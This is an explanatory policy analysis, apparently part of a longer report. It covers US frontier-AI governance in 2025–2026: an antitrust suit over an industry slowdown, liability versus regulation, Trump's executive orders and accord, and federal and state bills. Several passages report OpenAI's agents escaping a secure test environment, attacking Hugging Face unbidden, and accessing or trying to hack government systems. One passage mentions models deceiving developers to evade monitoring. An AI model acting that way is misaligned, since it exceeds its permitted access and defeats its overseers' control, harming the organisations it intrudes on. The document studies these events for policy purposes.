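The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests on executives' public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no leaked emails, secret witnesses or minutes of meetings, and that it describes the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In the complaint, Amodei's essay is the alleged offer, and the replies of Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis are the alleged acceptance. The subscribers' lawyers also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence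 that he knew the plan was legally dangerous.

To win, the subscribers have to show that there was a commitment to hold back products and that they lost something because of it. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei about pacing the frontier, and Musk posted "Dario is right", but people can share an opinion without promising each other anything. The subscribers got better evidence on 15 September, when OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That matters a great deal if the companies discussed release dates, but hardly at all if they were comparing security methods.

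The subscribers do not accuse the companies of faking their fears. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety. They also do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for rules. The lawsuit is therefore compatible with Sacks's challenge, but also supports the companies' claim that a joint slowdown is legally risky. News reports on the case date from September, before any court had ruled on it.

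### What the companies have actually done

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of stronger models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026, seven months before its CEO, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. This is the best evidence for Sacks's suspicion that Anthropic sacrifices little by issuing its warnings.

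The decision fits Anthropic's argument that if one company pauses alone, the only thing that changes is who is in front. But a promise like that is most useful when it is hard to keep, and outsiders now have less reason to rely on the next one. OpenAI had given itself a similar option in April 2025, when it wrote into its safety policy that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

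By the end of November Anthropic had slowed down a little on its own, waiting 14 days and postponing pretraining by at least six weeks. It needed no waiver or law to do this, so Sacks was right that it could. But if Lifland is right that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities only a little, it is weak evidence that Anthropic is willing to make a large sacrifice.

OpenAI has paused training in response to accidents. It first did so after the July attack on Hugging Face. On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that the company was pausing training for a second time. These pauses give some support to Sacks's view that developers will act when their products go wrong, but the second escape shows that the first pause had not fixed the problem.

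Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals, but Google does not appear to have announced a comparable delay. A company may slow down without announcing it, to avoid alarming investors or giving lawyers more evidence. The public record could be missing some of these slowdowns, as well as accidents.

Without any agreement with a competitor, an AI company can publish a condition for delaying a model, let outsiders check it, and keep to it when a rival is about to release something better. Whether companies do this would be a better test of them than whether they stop completely.

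### Can lawsuits take the place of regulation?

Sacks answers doubts that AI companies will restrain themselves by saying that people hurt by their products can sue. These lawsuits fall under tort law, the part of the law that compensates people for harm, and the rules vary from state to state.

In an ordinary negligence case, a victim has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, that this carelessness harmed her, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. She can sometimes sue for a defective product instead, which usually means showing that a safer design or a better warning was possible. Courts have not settled when AI software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with such a claim against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, but did not decide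 whether the company was liable.

Each of these is harder to prove with AI. There is little agreement about what a reasonably careful frontier company does, and the company holds the evidence. If a criminal used the model, its developer will say the criminal caused the harm. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack may never learn which model wrote the malicious code, or whether any did.

Some victims could prove that a company's negligence caused their losses and still recover nothing. Most states apply some form of a rule that generally bars people from recovering purely financial losses in a negligence case unless they also suffered an injury or property damage. If a botnet of the kind Amodei fears shut down the internet for a week, thousands of shops might lose sales and have no claim.

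A company can also cause more harm than it can pay for, which economists call being "judgment-proof". Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 per cent risk each year of an accident that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion a year. If it could remove the risk for $3 billion a year, society would gain $7 billion a year, but the company would save money by doing nothing. Richer companies have more to lose, so lawsuits deter them better than they deter a start-up with a dangerous model. Lawsuits can't deter any company from causing human extinction, because no court would be left to hear the case.

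Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when companies understand the risks better than officials do, and it saves the cost of supervising people who never harm anyone. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the damage or might escape being sued. Frontier AI fits both descriptions. Anthropic and OpenAI know far more about their models than any government agency does, which supports Sacks's position, but the worst accidents would be too large or too hard to trace for the threat of a lawsuit to deter them. Shavell concluded that societies often need both liability and regulation.

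The July attack shows a limit of lawsuits. Hugging Face would have had an unusually easy case, because OpenAI admits its agents were responsible. But Amodei says the attack did minimal economic damage, so a court would probably have awarded very little. The incident was alarming because of what similar agents might do later, and a victim can't normally collect damages for a disaster that didn't happen.

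Changes to tort law could narrow this gap. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk* (2024) that courts add punitive damages when a small accident reveals a risk of a much larger one that no company could pay for. Governments could also require developers to buy insurance, as they do with drivers, so that an insurer with its own money at stake would inspect the models. Compulsory insurance would need a new law, and judges would have to go well beyond their usual practice to award the damages Weil proposes. Someone who wants liability to replace regulation, as Sacks does, has good reason to support both.

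## Did US policy match "full speed ahead", and how did politicians respond?

For about fifteen months, Trump's government did most of what Sacks wanted. It repealed the main federal rules on frontier AI, promised to beat China and tried to stop the states from making their own rules. From April 2026 it became more cautious, arranging to examine the strongest models before release and temporarily restricting one of them. Congress passed no law on any of this, so a frontier company's safety duties still come mostly from state law and its own promises.

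### The orders of 2025

Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to tell the government about the training and share the results of its safety tests. The company did not need permission to release the model.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and companies no longer had a federal duty to report their tests. Three days later he signed a replacement that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack. A later president could revoke Trump's orders just as quickly.

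The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025 and proposed more than 90 federal actions. Trump promised to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", and Sacks told reporters that "we want the United States to win that race", the trade publication CIO Dive reported. Sacks, Michael Kratsios and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, signed the plan's introduction, which calls the plan "our roadmap to victory" in the copy posted by the blogger Ernest Chiang.

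Most of the plan matched that language. It called for faster permits for data centres, more exports of American AI and fewer regulations. But it also recommended research into how models work and how to control them, and government tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sacks put his name to this plan, which treated some dangers of frontier AI as real, a year before he accused others of fear-mongering.

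In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. He also told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a proposal for a national law that would override state ones.

Only Congress or a court can cancel a state law; a president cannot do it by order. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Justice Department did join a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), but the Colorado law concerns discrimination by algorithms and has little to do with catastrophic risk. California's law on frontier AI took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order.

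*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI had openly argued for licensing powerful models a few years earlier. By the time of the report, the federal government was opposing state rules on frontier AI that were much weaker than licensing.

### The order postponed in May 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose ability to carry out cyberattacks alarmed officials. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the administration's statements and actions to that announcement. Officials had spent months dismissing the idea that AI threatened national security. On 5 May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, announced voluntary agreements that gave it access to several companies' frontier models before release, according to the accounting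 firm EY.

Trump planned to sign a broader order at a ceremony with technology executives on 21 May. He called it off, saying that he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. PBS quoted him explaining that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

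The main dispute was over how long the government could have a new model before other selected users received it. The May draft allowed up to 90 days. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was an eternity in frontier AI and could slow American companies while China raced ahead. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR compared the draft with the signed order. The signed version cut the limit to 30 days, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The only other notable change was to add the secretary of commerce to the officials who had to be consulted.

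Sacks had left the White House eight weeks earlier, so any influence he had came from his access to Trump. It is hard to say how much of the change he caused, because EY reports that White House officials had also raised concerns, and the companies had obvious reasons to object without his prompting.

As far as the drafts show, he also didn't make a strict order voluntary. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, and the two differences BGR noted don't concern whether companies had to take part.

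Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, told Basu that Trump listens to many experts and that his open line to technology leaders had widened America's lead. Calling a president is ordinary lobbying, and nobody has shown that the callers coordinated. But Sacks and the executives changed a government policy in private, and many of them had money at stake. People who object to the influence of AI safety donors have at least as much reason to object to this.

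### What the June order requires

Trump signed the shorter version without a ceremony on 2 June, and it appeared in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The full text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up two things.

One was a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary arrangement that lets developers ask for that decision, give the government early access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it next.

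Suppose that on 1 March a company finishes a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The company can ask the NSA whether the model is covered. If it is, the company can let the government examine it for up to 30 days, until 31 March. The model then goes to trusted partners, perhaps a bank or a power company that needs to fix its systems before criminals get a similar tool. The company chooses when to release the model to the public.

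The 30 days are a maximum and end when trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does, although news reports often described the arrangement as a 30-day review before release. A company could offer the government five days, or none, without breaking any rule. If officials found something alarming on the last day, they could ask the company to wait, but the order gives them no power to require it. Trump also added a clause saying that the section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

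The review covers only hacking. It would not cover a model that was poor at cyberattacks but could help someone make a biological weapon, or most of what Coxon and Benton fear.

It is hard to say whether Biden's order or Trump's is stricter. Biden required companies to report their own test results. Trump only invites companies to take part, but those that accept let government experts try the model themselves, which may reveal more than a written report would. OpenAI said within days that it would comply, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. Trump's arrangement is weakest against a company that has something to hide, because it can decline. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought Trump had laid the groundwork for workable regulation but made none of it compulsory.

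### The government's actions against Anthropic

The administration was much less gentle with Anthropic. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then moved to label the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation intended mainly for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the label.

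Although this was a heavy use of government power over an AI company, it fits "full speed ahead" quite well. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use AI, and it tried to punish the company for keeping some.

The restriction on Fable 5 in June is the better counterexample. The government limited foreign access to the model because of its capabilities, within weeks of Trump's promise that he was not creating a licensing system. Fortune interpreted this as licensing in practice. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, likewise described a bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

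If they are right, Sacks's "DMV for AI" already exists in a worse form than the one he warned about. A company that depends on the goodwill of the White House can't read the rules in advance or appeal a decision, as a driver at the DMV can, and a president who dislikes its chief executive could treat it more harshly than its rivals. Phillips (2026) reported in *Trump unloads on tech titans pushing for slowdown on emerging industry* that Trump singled out Amodei by name on 14 September while rejecting guardrails.

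According to second-hand accounts of the September dispute, Trump also mentioned the government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI. The phrase doesn't refer to a particular law, so the best guide to its meaning is the powers his government had already used or threatened to use.

The criminal part probably means the laws against computer crime. In the June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The main statute generally requires that someone meant to gain access without permission. It can be used against a criminal who tells a model to rob a bank, but it is hard to apply to the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had ordered.

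The government can control exports, choose what it buys, and act against companies that deceive consumers. Officials can use these powers to put pressure on an AI company, but Congress did not create any of them to decide whether a frontier model is safe to release in the United States. Trump was right that he already had ways to stop a company from doing some things. But using them to decide which models can be released would mean stretching old laws, and a company that sued might well win.

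### The response in Congress and on the right

In *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, a column in the conservative Washington Examiner, Doescher (2026) complained that Democrats had "marched in lockstep" behind the heads of the AI companies. Most of the members of Congress who called for action after Coxon's posts were Democrats, but this description omits Republicans who had already written their own bills.

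In September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, proposed making frontier developers submit their models to federal testing. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on the oversight of advanced AI, had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors when it appeared on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Obernolte, its lead sponsor, is a California Republican.

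The Republican leaders of the House were slower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that eleven AI bills had passed committee but none had reached a full House vote. One would have required outside audits and incident reports from developers of advanced AI. House leaders decide which bills come to the floor, so the delay reflects their priorities more than a lack of proposals. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) found that week that members of the two chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow.

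Sanders went furthest, proposing to ban superintelligence and asking Trump to seek an AI treaty with China. The treaty idea was mocked as begging in the captions of Sacks's Fox interview. According to SmokingJoe's summary of the interview, Sacks had been arguing against global pacts "that China is unlikely to join". The easiest way to test that forecast is to ask China. A formal treaty would also need the votes of 67 senators, which may be harder to get than China's agreement.

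At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump rejected "globalist" control of AI. His administration had held that position since at least September 2025, when Kratsios told the Security Council that America rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally. The position still allowed a deal with one country, and in the same month as Trump's UN remarks, he and Xi agreed on their channel for AI incidents. The channel is closer to a hotline than to the treaty Sanders had asked for.

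Some of Sacks's most persistent critics are on Trump's own side. Steve Bannon, who was Trump's chief strategist in 2017, has complained since 2025 that technology investors have too much influence over the president. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, opposed the push to override state AI laws, and so did Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress from Georgia. They object over issues such as jobs, children and the right of states to govern themselves, which have little to do with effective altruism. Sacks's account of a network of left-leaning donors and former Biden officials doesn't explain their criticism.

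Other Republicans look for a middle position. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas has argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast, Hashim and colleagues report.

Republicans also disagreed with the industry over China. At hearings in early December, members of both parties attacked Jensen Huang over Nvidia chips that allegedly reached China through the company Megaspeed. According to Hashim and colleagues, Huang said he hadn't known about it, and the Republican congressman Brian Mast accused him of "very willful blindness". A politician who believes that whoever wins AI wins has a strong reason to want tighter control over the companies, at least over where their chips go.

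Basu found people inside AI companies who feared that warnings about catastrophe would start to sound like opposition to Trump. If that happened, taking such a warning seriously would hurt a Republican politically, and a Democrat would be tempted to repeat one without checking it.

### The accord of 29 September

Trump's next steps were hard to reconcile with the word "hoax". The weekend after his posts, he announced a new AI czar position. On 29 September he hosted industry leaders at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord.

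*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms of Trump's safety accord with six AI companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but in practice it is voluntary, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it. The text also mentions possible future "laws or regulations".

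Sacks celebrated on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. This was consistent with his argument all month that safety was the developers' job. Amodei signed too, but called the accord "a start". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

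Biden had secured similar promises in July 2023, when seven companies agreed at the White House to let outsiders test their models before release. Four of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed Trump's accord three years later, which suggests the first promises were not enough. On the day they signed Trump's accord, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

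Trump also signed an order that day replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Coxon had used "superintelligence" to mean AI that he thought might kill everyone, whereas the new official term also covers simple AI, such as programs that sort mail.

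The accord did lead to some organised work. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (*White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

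On 3 December the leaders of the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that still calls the accord nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

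A public deadline makes a voluntary promise easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether the auditors have been hired. The auditors' quality is harder to check, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and the accord offers no obvious remedy if it does.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had made three serious proposals on frontier AI, but Congress had enacted none. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

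| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before every release of an advanced model | Models must meet government standards |
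| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | The government may set them |

The SAFE AI Act, the strongest proposal, would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, the development Amodei fears most. The act would also make developers liable when their models affect other people in unintended ways.

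The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not begin until July 2028. Amodei's forecast of an internet-wide attack by AI agents covered a period ending in September 2027, ten months earlier.

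None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a big change from the summer. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. According to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, that draft could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that it would do more harm than good because it displaced so much state law. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that the July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower but would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

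Trahan may have lost her Republican partner, Obernolte, by dropping that provision. He has not signed on to the revised bill, though she says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act is now the only one of the three bills with support from both parties, and only one Republican backs it. Democrats won the midterm elections and will control Congress from January, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto any that pass.

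### The state laws

The states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the main duties.

| Law | In force from | What large frontier developers must do |
|---|---|---|
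| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

None of these laws requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. New York's applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. Bad publicity will probably do more than the fine to make companies comply.

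Under California's law, losing control of a model generally counts as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured. The July attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it on that ground. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the June federal draft did not require actual harm, but left out a case that the state laws include, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

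### What can be traced to the September dispute?

Hallas credited Coxon's resignation with a new emphasis on AI reform, but most of the policy predates it. Mythos pushed the administration towards early testing in the spring, and Trump signed the resulting order in June. The FRONTIER Act, all three state laws and the committee votes on the eleven House bills also came before Coxon's posts.

The accord and the task force followed the dispute within weeks, and Trump dealt with the same executives whose warnings he had dismissed. The resignation may have led him to act sooner. But Basu describes the accord as a response to a series of safety failures, and more emerged between the "hoax" posts and the signing. In late September Nextgov, a news site on government technology, reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had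 tried to hack an Education Department website. Trump could have been concerned about these incidents while still believing that warnings about the end of humanity were a hoax.

The clearest sign of September's influence is the SAFE AI Act. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft that followed was the first federal bill to directly address the pace of AI development, the subject Amodei had made famous ten weeks earlier. But AI company employees had been asking for help with a slowdown since July, and the sponsors could have taken the idea from them. Notes or drafts from before 8 September would settle the question.
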